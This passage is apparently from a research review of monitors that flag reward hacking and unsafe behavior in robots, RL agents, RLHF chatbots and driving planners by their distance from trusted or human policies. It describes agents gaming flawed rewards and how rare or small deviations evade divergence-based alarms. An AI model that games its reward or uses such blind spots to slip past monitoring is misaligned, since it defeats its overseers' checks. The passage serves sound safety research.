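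Intervening can push a robot off its usual path and into situations that no demonstration covered. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested this with a moving object in the robot's workspace. A common kind of safety filter, the control barrier function, changes the robot's commands just enough to avoid a collision, which often makes the robot swerve. Their filter, PACS, slows or stops the robot along its planned path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so its inputs after the robot brakes still resemble those from the middle of a normal movement.

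In 100 simulated runs on each of three tasks, an unsafe standard controller completed 91% of runs on average. The swerving filter completed 4%. PACS completed 69% when it allowed contact only when the robot had stopped, and 72% when it allowed contact too gentle to cause pain or injury.

Up to a thousand times a second, PACS computes everywhere the robot and nearby objects could be in the next moments. It brakes the robot unless it can show that the robot could still stop safely, regardless of how human-like the robot's behavior is. This gives a direct guarantee against physical harm as long as sensor errors and object speeds stay within known limits, but only for hazards that engineers can write as rules about positions, speeds and forces. PACS would not brake if the robot gently poured coffee into a laptop, but a monitor trained on demonstrations might flag this as unusual.

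## Does distance from a trusted policy reveal reward hacking?

Unlike a robot that drops a nut, an agent that hacks its reward has succeeded at what it was trained to do, because it gets a high score for doing something its designers did not want. It may act smoothly and consistently, so the signs of confusion that FIPER and STAC measure are of little help. A better clue may be that a trusted policy would act differently.

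### How a parked car raises the average speed

In the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues, the trained policy sets the acceleration of some of the cars, using the positions and speeds of those cars and their nearest neighbors. Its reward is the average speed of all the cars, and it earns a high reward by stopping a car on the on-ramp.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and letting it in would slow everyone to 25 meters per second. If the car stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 can keep driving at 30, which raises the average over all 21 cars to 28.6 even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

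Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes care. Training on them reduced the true reward in five cases, and in four of those the drop came suddenly as the networks grew. In the traffic simulation, small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, but the behavior changed abruptly in larger networks, which learned to stop on the ramp. Good results from slightly smaller networks would have given little warning, so Pan and colleagues proposed comparing each new policy with one that people had already checked.

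### The Polynomaly test

The Polynomaly benchmark has four traffic tasks and one pandemic task. For each task, the researchers trained networks of various sizes and estimated each resulting policy's true reward from 5 to 32 runs. One of them then labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the other policies'. They excluded the ambiguous policies, which probably makes the test easier than real use. The detector must recover these labels without access to the true reward.

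The trusted policy is one of the small networks, and in the on-ramp task its hidden layer has only four units. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy 5 times in traffic, or 32 times in the pandemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the pandemic, take the situation that the unknown policy has reached and compute both policies' action probabilities there.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities.
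4. Combine the distances from all the steps into one score, using either their mean or their range.

The table gives the AUROC of three such detectors.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
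| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. In the parked-car example (third row), the mean distances do little better than guessing. An engineer would not know in advance whether to use the mean or the range.

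With so few policies, chance could explain much of a detector's score. The bottleneck task has 9 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 27 pairs, and the mean distances order 24 of them correctly. A detector that assigned scores at random would do at least that well about 3% of the time, and would reach 81.0% on the first task about 9% of the time. Together, the five results for mean Jensen–Shannon are better than random scores would usually produce, but they are too few to establish which detector is best.

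Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score across all thresholds. F-1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged policies that are problematic. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, which is no better than flagging all ten policies.

The test also evaluates whole policies after complete runs. Such a score could help someone decide whether to deploy a network, but a policy with a good average could still do something terrible once. The test doesn't measure whether an alarm would go off before a particular car blocked the ramp.

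### Small changes that add up

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), an earlier version of *Correlated Proxies*, argues that comparing action probabilities has a more basic problem. A small change in the probabilities can lead to very different situations, and a large change may not affect the outcome.

For example, in the diabetes simulation, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes and the reward favors spending less on insulin. Suppose for illustration that the reference policy's doses have a standard deviation of 40% of their mean, and the agent lowers the mean by 20%. This shift of half a standard deviation gives a KL divergence of only 0.125 nats per dose. The average over a day is still 0.125 nats, but the patient has received a fifth less insulin, and the effect on glucose shows up in the occupancy measure.

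Adding up the divergences over the day's 288 doses, instead of averaging them, would give 36 nats, which is overwhelming evidence that the doses did not come from the reference policy. But harmless differences would also add up. An agent that alternated between doses 20% too high and 20% too low would reach the same 36 nats, even though the patient would get the usual total amount of insulin.

Rare acts, like small steady ones, can cause serious harm while adding little divergence per step. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of swerving toward the edge, and the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The KL divergence is about 0.006 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 63% chance of going over the cliff, compared with 0.1% for the reference policy.

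Their example of a robot that waters tomatoes shows that comparing action probabilities can even rank policies in the wrong order. The robot can go to a sprinkler, where its sensors register every tomato as watered. The policy that stays at the sprinkler is closer to the reference policy in action probabilities than the policy the designers want is. The desired policy is closer in occupancy, because it and the reference policy both spend most of their time watering tomatoes.

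But even a perfect measure of occupancy contains no information about the goal. In the diabetes simulation, Pan and colleagues treat low cost as the true goal and low health risk as the flawed proxy, so a policy that gives extra insulin is hacking its reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reverse the two, so hacking means giving too little. The same extra insulin could therefore be a hack in one study and an improvement in the other, even at the same distance from the reference policy.

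### Correlated proxies

The 2025 version of *Correlated Proxies* makes the link between distance and reward hacking precise. A proxy reward is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r, where r > 0, over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. The correlation can be very different outside the reference policy's situations and actions. In the parked-car task, Pan and colleagues measured a negative correlation between the two rewards on their own networks' runs.

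Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on how much the true reward has improved:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − r²) χ²(μ‖μ₀)] }

- π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference policy.
- R is the true reward and R̃ is the proxy.
- J is a policy's average reward, with later steps discounted.
- σ_R and σ_R̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Dividing by them puts both rewards on the same scale.
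- μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the two policies, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between them.

The true reward improves by at least the gain in the proxy minus a penalty for distance, all divided by the correlation. The theorem requires the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. Under the reference policy, the error has variance 1 − r². A new policy can gain from the error by visiting situations where it inflates the proxy most, but the gain is at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². The penalty subtracts this maximum gain.

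For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the penalty is 0.6, and the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the penalty is 1.2 and the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen, but it may also have risen a great deal.

An alarm based on this bound would therefore flag policies that the theorem doesn't guarantee will improve the true reward, a much larger group than policies that are hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation r between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound isn't positive for any policy. The problem is worse when the correlation is weak. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and with a correlation of 0.3 the bound is positive only if the gain is more than 95% of that maximum.

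No similar guarantee is possible for action probabilities. For any correlation below 1, any of a broad family of divergences and any way of scaling the penalty, there is an environment where the penalized proxy improves and the true reward falls. As with the cliff, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a good situation forever, and the new policy doubles it. If that chance goes from 1% to 2%, the KL divergence in that situation is only 0.004 nats per step, but the agent spends a third less discounted time there.

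### Penalizing actions or occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). It maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty:

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ‖μ₀),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can list every situation in a realistic simulation, so ORPO estimates the divergence with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's situations and actions from those of the reference policy. A perfectly trained discriminator would output ln(μ/μ₀), the logarithm of how much more often the agent visits a situation and takes that action there. ORPO uses this output to lower the reward for things that the agent does more often than the reference policy does.

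They tested the method in five environments, each with its own reference policy. The traffic policy was a network that imitated the Intelligent Driver Model, and the diabetes policy was one that imitated a standard automatic insulin controller. The pandemic policy imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. In the tomato world, they trained a policy on the true reward and made 10% of its actions random. In the fifth environment, they trained a small chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model stands in for human ratings. The proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters, and the "true" reward came from one with 8 billion.

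The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using chi-squared penalties at whichever strength worked best. Higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands. For the tomato world and the chatbot, the first column shows results with the weakest penalty tested, which is close to no penalty, and the second shows results with the strongest, which nearly keeps the reference policy.

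| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −10.68 |
| Diabetes | −599.0 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.5 |
| Tomato world | 0.5 to 2.7 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot | 9.2 | 16.1 | 16.9 | same as action penalty |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the first column. The action penalty improved noticeably on the reference policy in the traffic and chatbot environments, but hardly at all in the tomato world and not at all in the pandemic or diabetes environments. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in all five. Its improvement was about 85% of that from training on the true reward in traffic and diabetes, but only about 16% in the pandemic.

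For the chatbot, the two penalties are mathematically the same. Its answers don't affect which prompt comes next, so two policies can differ only in their answers. The choice between chi-squared and KL still mattered. A language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference policy's, and the chatbots trained with chi-squared won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons in each of the five training runs. In one of the KL runs, the chatbot hacked its reward and won only 12%.

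These results depend on choosing λ by looking at the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. The 2024 version tested a rule that needs only the divergences. It picks the λ at which the divergence drops the most compared with a slightly weaker penalty. With KL penalties in traffic, policies chosen by this rule scored −1.25 thousand with the occupancy penalty and −55.1 thousand with the action penalty, so only the occupancy penalty stopped the cars from parking. In diabetes, the rule picked too weak a penalty, and even the occupancy version scored −159 thousand or worse, less than half as good as the reference policy.

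### From a penalty to an alarm

A distance can work well as a penalty without being good at detecting reward hacking, but in the 2024 version, Laidlaw and colleagues also tested detection directly. They divided each training run into ten segments and counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy had higher proxy reward and lower true reward than the reference policy. They then measured how well each KL divergence separated the hacking segments from the others.

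| Environment | AUROC, occupancy | AUROC, actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato world | 100% | 89% |
| Traffic | 100% | 98% |
| Diabetes | 99% | 79% |
| Pandemic | 94% | 82% |

These figures are much better than those from Polynomaly, even for actions. The reference policy may be part of the reason, since in traffic it imitated a model of human driving instead of being a tiny network. But the test was also easier in one respect, because it probably included few policies that had moved far from the reference policy by finding a better way to do the task, and such policies are the most likely to cause false alarms. The tested policies came from runs that optimized a flawed reward under penalties of different strengths. Strongly penalized runs stayed close to the reference policy and mostly did not hack, while weakly penalized runs moved far from it and did.

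Theory gives some support for the detection rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any true reward whatsoever,

|J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)| ≤ Σ |μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a)|.

A policy that loses more than 0.2 compared with the reference policy must therefore have an occupancy distance above 0.2. An alarm at that threshold would catch every such policy if it could measure the distance exactly. The corresponding bound for action probabilities is looser by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Neither bound limits the number of false alarms.

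Detecting rare catastrophes requires a very low threshold. If a policy does something terrible in one step out of a thousand and earns the full reward of 1 on every other step, it loses only 0.001 per step on average. A few runs could easily produce a difference that small by chance.

Measuring occupancy takes a lot of data. For each training update in the diabetes simulation, ORPO used 100,000 steps from the agent, or nearly a year of treatment at five minutes per dose. It used 40,000 steps in the traffic simulation and 3,860 simulated days in the pandemic one. Laidlaw and colleagues do not claim that these are minimums, and a simulator can generate such data quickly. But a patient whose pump gave too little insulin would become ill before a hospital could collect a year of data.

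The delay is shorter when the agent does something blatant. Human drivers almost never stand on a ramp for ten minutes, so one run is enough to reveal a car that does. A trained discriminator can also score each step immediately, but it learned from the agent's earlier runs, so its score may be uninformative the first time the agent tries something new. The observation scores in the robot experiments avoid the delay because they are based on a model of familiar situations only. They can flag a strange situation immediately, but they can't detect a change in how often the agent visits ordinary ones.

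### Tests of the distance itself

In 2026 two groups examined how well ORPO's distance works. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that ORPO's policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. The penalty for these visits should in theory be enormous, but ORPO updated the discriminator that estimates the distance only a few times per round, so the estimates were poor. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits.

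In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, Liu and colleagues found no such visits by any policy, but they caution that the discriminator may have failed to recognize rare situations. This is a weakness for an alarm, because a bad discriminator and a well-behaved agent both produce low scores. They also prove a bound on the average error of the estimated occupancy ratio. The part of the bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

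Their own method trains the agent against the worst true reward that is still r-correlated with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

standard deviations. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 0.9 and χ² equal to 1, this guarantees an improvement of 0.46 instead of 0.375. Some algebra shows that the new bound is positive in exactly the same cases as the old one, however, so an alarm that went off whenever the bound fell below zero would flag the same policies.

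Both bounds also require a value for r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in diabetes.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for cases where the desired policy is far from the reference policy. They used four small grid worlds, including one with tomatoes. For each, they trained three policies: a safe one in a version where hacking was impossible, one that hacked the flawed reward, and one that learned from the true reward. They estimated occupancy from 1,000 runs and checked whether any λ would make ORPO's objective rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two.

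Often no suitable λ existed. A penalty strong enough to rule out the hack would usually have ruled out the improvement too. For policies that turned the learned values into action probabilities with a softmax, a suitable λ existed for all ten training seeds in one world and for none in the other three. For policies that took the action with the highest learned value, except for a 5% chance of a random one, a suitable λ existed for 0% to 60% of seeds, depending on the world and the divergence.

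This result weakens the case for a penalty more than the case for an alarm. A penalty has to outweigh the extra proxy reward that hacking earns, while an alarm only requires the hack to be farther from the trusted policy than the good policy is. A hack could be farther away and still earn so much proxy reward that no penalty weight λ works. Opryshko and colleagues do not report the distances separately, so it is unclear how often an alarm would have confused the hack with the good policy.

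Their own method does not use a reference policy. When the agent receives a reward it did not predict, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and one without, then compares the two by the agent's current estimate of what is valuable. If the experience makes the agent worse by that estimate, the method discards the experience. It avoided hacking in all four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, but it needs initial data that contain no hacking.

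People can also compare the agent's behavior with the reference policy's and decide which is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, pair runs of the agent with runs of a reference policy and collect preferences between them. Where the preferences contradict the proxy reward, the method corrects the reward, mostly by lowering it for the behavior people rejected. On environments from Pan and colleagues' work, it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. A monitor could similarly use distance to select runs for people to review. This would take their time but would not treat every unusual run as bad.

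### Language and image models

Developers who train language models with RLHF routinely track the KL divergence from the model they started with. A rising value shows that the model is changing but is a poor guide to whether the change is bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can learn a superficial trick such as a flattering tone with very little effect on the overall divergence. The swerve in the cliff problem likewise has little effect on the overall divergence.

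*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) tested KL divergence as a detector of reward hacking in an image generator trained on several rewards at once. Human experts judged that the generator had begun to hack one of the rewards by training step 200. The divergence spiked sharply, which could serve as a warning. But all the rewards changed suddenly at the same time, so an engineer could not have told from the spikes which one the generator was exploiting.

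The choice of what to compare may matter more than the formula for distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares a reward model's internal representations of responses instead of word probabilities. It measures how far the representation of each response lies from those of the starting model's responses, scaled by how much those normally vary. A statistical test flags responses that are too far away, and reward-hacked responses were consistently outliers. Because the reward model learned to represent what people care about in a response, a harmless change of wording may move the representation less than it moves the word probabilities.

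*RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that read an output and estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is an example of reward hacking. It uses no reference policy. Unlike a distance measure, such a judge can take the goal into account. But it has trouble with unfamiliar cases, as the robot monitors did with new tasks. Fine-tuning raised the judge's average AUROC across sources of examples but lowered it on one collection, School of Reward Hacks.

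## Does driving like a human mean driving safely?

The reference policies in the reward-hacking experiments were mostly small networks, formulas and simulated controllers. Driving researchers can compare machines with real people because they have plenty of recordings of human driving, including 1,300 hours in the nuPlan dataset alone. They have used such recordings to build several measures of how closely a machine's driving resembles a person's. They can also count collisions, so they can check whether more human-like driving is also safer.

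Nearly all of this evidence concerns offline scores, which an evaluator computes from a recording or simulation. There is much less evidence about alarms that run inside a moving car.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2019) built an early score of this kind in *Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving*. They trained one network to drive and a second to tell short stretches of its steering and speed from a person's. They rated driving as more human-like when the second network gave a higher probability that it was human. They thought people find it easier to share the road with a car that drives as they do, but did not think human driving was superior. Several human-driven cars had already crashed into autonomous ones, and experts suspected that this was partly because the autonomous cars didn't drive like people.

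Another reason to expect departures from human driving to be dangerous is that other people on the road act on what they expect a car to do. A robot arm folding a towel, by contrast, can move strangely without affecting anyone.

### Three ways to score human-likeness

The simplest score is displacement. An evaluator stops a recording, gives a planner the scene up to that moment and has it plan the next few seconds. If p̂ᵢ is the planned position at step i and pᵢ is the position the human driver reached, then

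average displacement error = (1/N) Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖.

The final displacement error uses only the last of the N positions. Both are open-loop scores, because the car never carries out the plan.

Displacement measures how far a plan is from one recorded human path, as if that were the only way a person would drive the scene. A person might have taken a gap in traffic or waited for the next one, but the recording shows only one choice. Much of the error also comes from timing. A planner that drives 1 meter per second slower than the human is 3 meters behind after 3 seconds, even if it follows the same line. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that 79% of one planner's plans were more than 1 meter ahead of or behind the human's position after 3 seconds, but only 32% were more than 1 meter to the side.

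Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe a fuller score in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, a competition that the driverless-car company Waymo runs. Its aim is to produce believable traffic for testing self-driving software. The realism score works as follows:

1. The competing program receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and a map, and simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times.
2. The evaluator takes nine measurements in each simulated future. Four describe motion (speed and acceleration, both forward and in turning). Three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision). Two describe the road (distance to its edge, and leaving it).
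3. For each measurement, the evaluator makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability of the value in the human recording.
4. The evaluator averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time, converts the average back to a likelihood between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average over the nine measurements. Collisions and leaving the road count double.

The challenge score is high when the human recording is likely under the agent's distribution. Surprisal instead measures how unlikely the agent's actions are under a human model. Like the reference-first divergence KL(Q‖P), the challenge score penalizes an agent much more for omitting human behavior than for adding bizarre behavior.

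Suppose a simulated car crashes in one of its 32 eight-second futures, or about once every four minutes of driving, while the human driver did not crash. The collision likelihood falls from 1 to about 31/32. Collisions have 2/11 of the total weight, so the overall score falls by only about 0.006.

Some teams designed their programs to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues note that this could make the traffic less realistic, because real traffic includes distracted drivers and some crashes. The challenge rewards realistic traffic, which is a different goal from safe traffic.

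Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) score in the other direction in *SPACeR*. Their agents learn by self-play, which means driving among copies of themselves, and choose among 200 short movements five times a second. Besides rewards for reaching a goal and penalties for crashing, each movement earns

ln h(a | s),

which is minus its surprisal under a human model h. The training also penalizes KL(P‖Q), the agent-first divergence from the same model. The two terms overlap, because KL(P‖Q) equals the average surprisal minus the entropy of the agent's choices. On its own, the reward favors always making the most likely human movement, and the entropy in the KL term leaves room for variety.

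This score needs only a human model and the agent's action, so it can be computed for situations nobody recorded. In principle it could run in a moving car, although Chang and colleagues used it only in training. Displacement and the challenge score cannot be computed during a drive, because both require a recording of what a person did next in the same scene.

CAT-K, the imitation model that served as the human model, had the highest realism score in the challenge at 0.766, compared with 0.741 for SPACeR and 0.710 for plain self-play. But it was not the safest of the three. It had a collision rate of 6% and left the road in 9% of cases, and Chang and colleagues report lower rates of both for SPACeR.

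### Close to the human path and still dangerous

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared a planner's displacement from a human driver's path with the danger it creates. Their test, FluidTest, uses 151 rare and difficult scenes. Annotators saw each planner's path next to an expert human driver's and judged whether the difference added a threat. Language models and human reviewers then sorted the threats into 32 kinds, from collision risks to poor use of lanes, based on California's driver handbook. Three of the researchers labeled one planner's results separately and agreed in 79% of cases.

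| Planner | Average displacement over 5 seconds | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner closest to the human path added threats most often (65%), and the farthest one added them least often (51%). That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. But the planners differ by only 18 centimeters in displacement, and three planners are too few to show that staying closer makes driving worse. The result does show that a planner can have a small average displacement and still add a threat in most scenes.

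If anything, the test favored displacement. Annotators judged only the threats a plan added relative to the expert's path, so an exact copy of that path could not add any, even if the expert was driving badly.

Displacement was more useful within a single planner. When Sun and colleagues sorted plans into ten groups by displacement, the groups with larger errors had more threats. Errors measured over 5 seconds were more informative than errors measured over 3, because many plans go wrong only once the car has entered the path of other traffic or ended up in the wrong lane. Different planners also had large displacement in many of the same scenes. The worst 10% of scenes for Poutine and for RAP overlapped by 56%, compared with about 10% or less by chance.

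The relationship weakens across planners because displacement ignores the direction of an error. A path one meter closer to a parked truck than the human drove is dangerous, but a path one meter farther away has the same displacement and may be safer than the human's. Planners differ in their mix of harmful and harmless errors, so a company could use displacement to decide which of one planner's scenes to review, but not to decide which of two planners is safer. An existing score based on human ratings of the plans did even worse. Of the plans with the highest ratings, 40% added a threat.

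*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian et al., 2026) tested a planner called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. The planner's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 meters away) than in drives it completed (2.0 meters).

The design of the simulator may explain part of this. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) reports that HUGSIM adds vehicles the recorded driver never encountered to 81% of its scenarios, and that in a quarter of all scenarios one of these vehicles steers to collide with the car. A replay of the human drive, which does not react to the added vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. When an added vehicle is heading for the car, staying close to the recorded path means imitating a driver who was in a different situation.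 A model of human driving that took the added vehicle into account might predict braking or swerving instead.

Zhang and colleagues also improved the driving with tiny changes to the plans. Their program keeps the end of each plan fixed and smooths the points before it. For VaVAM, this reduced the average displacement by 3 centimeters and raised the simulator's driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. For another planner, UniAD, it increased the displacement by 3 centimeters, but the score still rose from 27.8 to 37.3. The original plans often required impossible or violent movements, which displacement doesn't measure because it is calculated separately for each position.

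### When the car carries out its plans

In closed-loop evaluation, the car acts on its plan, sees a new scene and plans again, so small errors can accumulate. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan to compare planners in both open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. The open-loop score combines errors in position and heading relative to the human driver. The closed-loop score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similar criteria. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

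| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, other cars react |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 80 |

Dauner and colleagues found a negative correlation between how well planners predicted the human driver's path and how well they drove in simulation. PDM-Open predicted the human path best, although its only inputs were the center line of the route and the car's own motion. Ignoring all other traffic is a serious fault in a driver, but it did little to lower PDM-Open's prediction score, because in that test the plan was never carried out and the other cars could not react.

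PDM-Hybrid provides the clearest evidence that displacement can fail to reflect how well a planner drives. It takes a plan from PDM-Closed and corrects only the part beyond the first 2 seconds, which the simulator's controller never uses. This doubled the open-loop score without improving the driving.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer planners in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement and the closed-loop driving score for seven planners, but the seven pairs they list give −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With so few planners, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest displacement and the second-worst driving score.

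A different open-loop score tracked closed-loop driving much better. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a plan on collisions, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. Across eight planners, its combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. It is still an offline score of a single plan, but it measures safety and progress directly instead of similarity to the human path.

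Even this result is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because the closed-loop score also penalizes slow driving. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with that score, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of the open-loop tests, so they were hard to tell apart on that measure. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

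Gao and colleagues studied failures in simple right-angle turns. On NAVSIM's turns, four leading models produced acceptable plans in 86% to 95% of cases. When six leading models drove turns in simulators built from real recordings, they passed 36% of the turns on average. Most failures did not involve another vehicle. The car often left the road or hit something beside it, stalled, or did not take the turn.

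Small errors in direction caused many of these failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees toward one side as it entered the junction made the models fail about a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimeters caused only one failure in 176 runs. Rotating the models' plans by a degree or two to correct the car's heading fixed about half of the failed turns tested, while rotating them by the same amount in random directions fixed almost none.

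An alarm based on displacement would have trouble catching a heading error early. A car that is 4 degrees off course has drifted 7 centimeters after traveling 1 meter, and 70 centimeters after 10. By the time the displacement is large, the car may already be leaving the road.

### Half an hour of human driving

A small amount of human data can nevertheless make driving safer. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving. An agent received +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. With this reward alone, a car may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as the other cars, which are copies of it, adapt.

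To discourage this, Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small imitation policy, the anchor, on recorded human driving. They then added a penalty to self-play:

λ E[ KL(τ‖π) ],

where τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over situations that π itself reaches. This penalty is reference-first, while SPACeR's was agent-first. Both made self-play more realistic, so a useful anchor does not depend on one particular direction.

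They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, with recorded human traffic replayed around the car. An at-fault collision is one that the tested car caused. They also tested SMART, an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset and then trained further in simulation.

| Method | Human driving data | Realism score | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
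| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchored self-play had an at-fault collision rate of 0.6% with 3 hours of human data and 1.4% with only 10 minutes. With 10 minutes, it also had a higher total collision rate than plain self-play, counting collisions that were not the car's fault. Using more than 3 hours of data did not improve its realism score.

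Cars trained with anchored self-play scored higher on realism and avoided collisions better than those trained with plain self-play, but they left the road more often. Cars trained by imitation scored higher still on realism, but their at-fault collision rate was more than double that of the anchored cars. The realism score therefore does not rank these systems by safety.

The anchor also made collisions less severe. Plain self-play caused 213 at-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes, and in 23.3% of them (about 50) the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, which carries a substantial risk of serious injury. An anchored policy caused 62 at-fault collisions, and only 2.0% of them (about one) were this severe.

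Speed is part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards, so a plain self-play agent hurries. It finished its episodes in an average of 38 steps and was on average 13.3 meters ahead of or behind the human driver. The anchored policy averaged 64 steps and 5.6 meters. The anchored cars also followed at longer distances, cut in less and yielded at intersections.

The anchor also helps the policy coordinate with people. When a policy trains with copies of itself, many ways of driving earn the same reward, but only some of them work among people. The anchor steers the policy toward one that people already use. The policy learns to avoid crashes from the reward and billions of practice steps, so the anchor does not have to supply that skill. The anchored policies drove much better than the anchors did.

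A policy trained only by imitation does not get this practice. Its movements look right most of the time, but a small error can take the car into situations that the training recordings do not cover. When SMART drove among copies of itself, its collision rate was about 6%, compared with 0.2% for the policy with the 30-minute anchor. The realism score depends mostly on ordinary movement and drops little for an occasional crash, so SMART could score highest and still collide more often.

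Human demonstrations used as an anchor in training only have to help choose among ways of driving that the reward already favors, while a runtime alarm based on them has to work without a reward. Plain self-play drove faster than a human would almost all the time but caused a collision in only 2.1% of scenes, so an alarm triggered by that speed would probably be false in most cases.

The experiment is limited because the replayed vehicles cannot react to the tested car, and some drive into it. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues also did not test the policies on real roads, and they say they do not fully understand how anchoring improves the driving.

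### Measuring surprise

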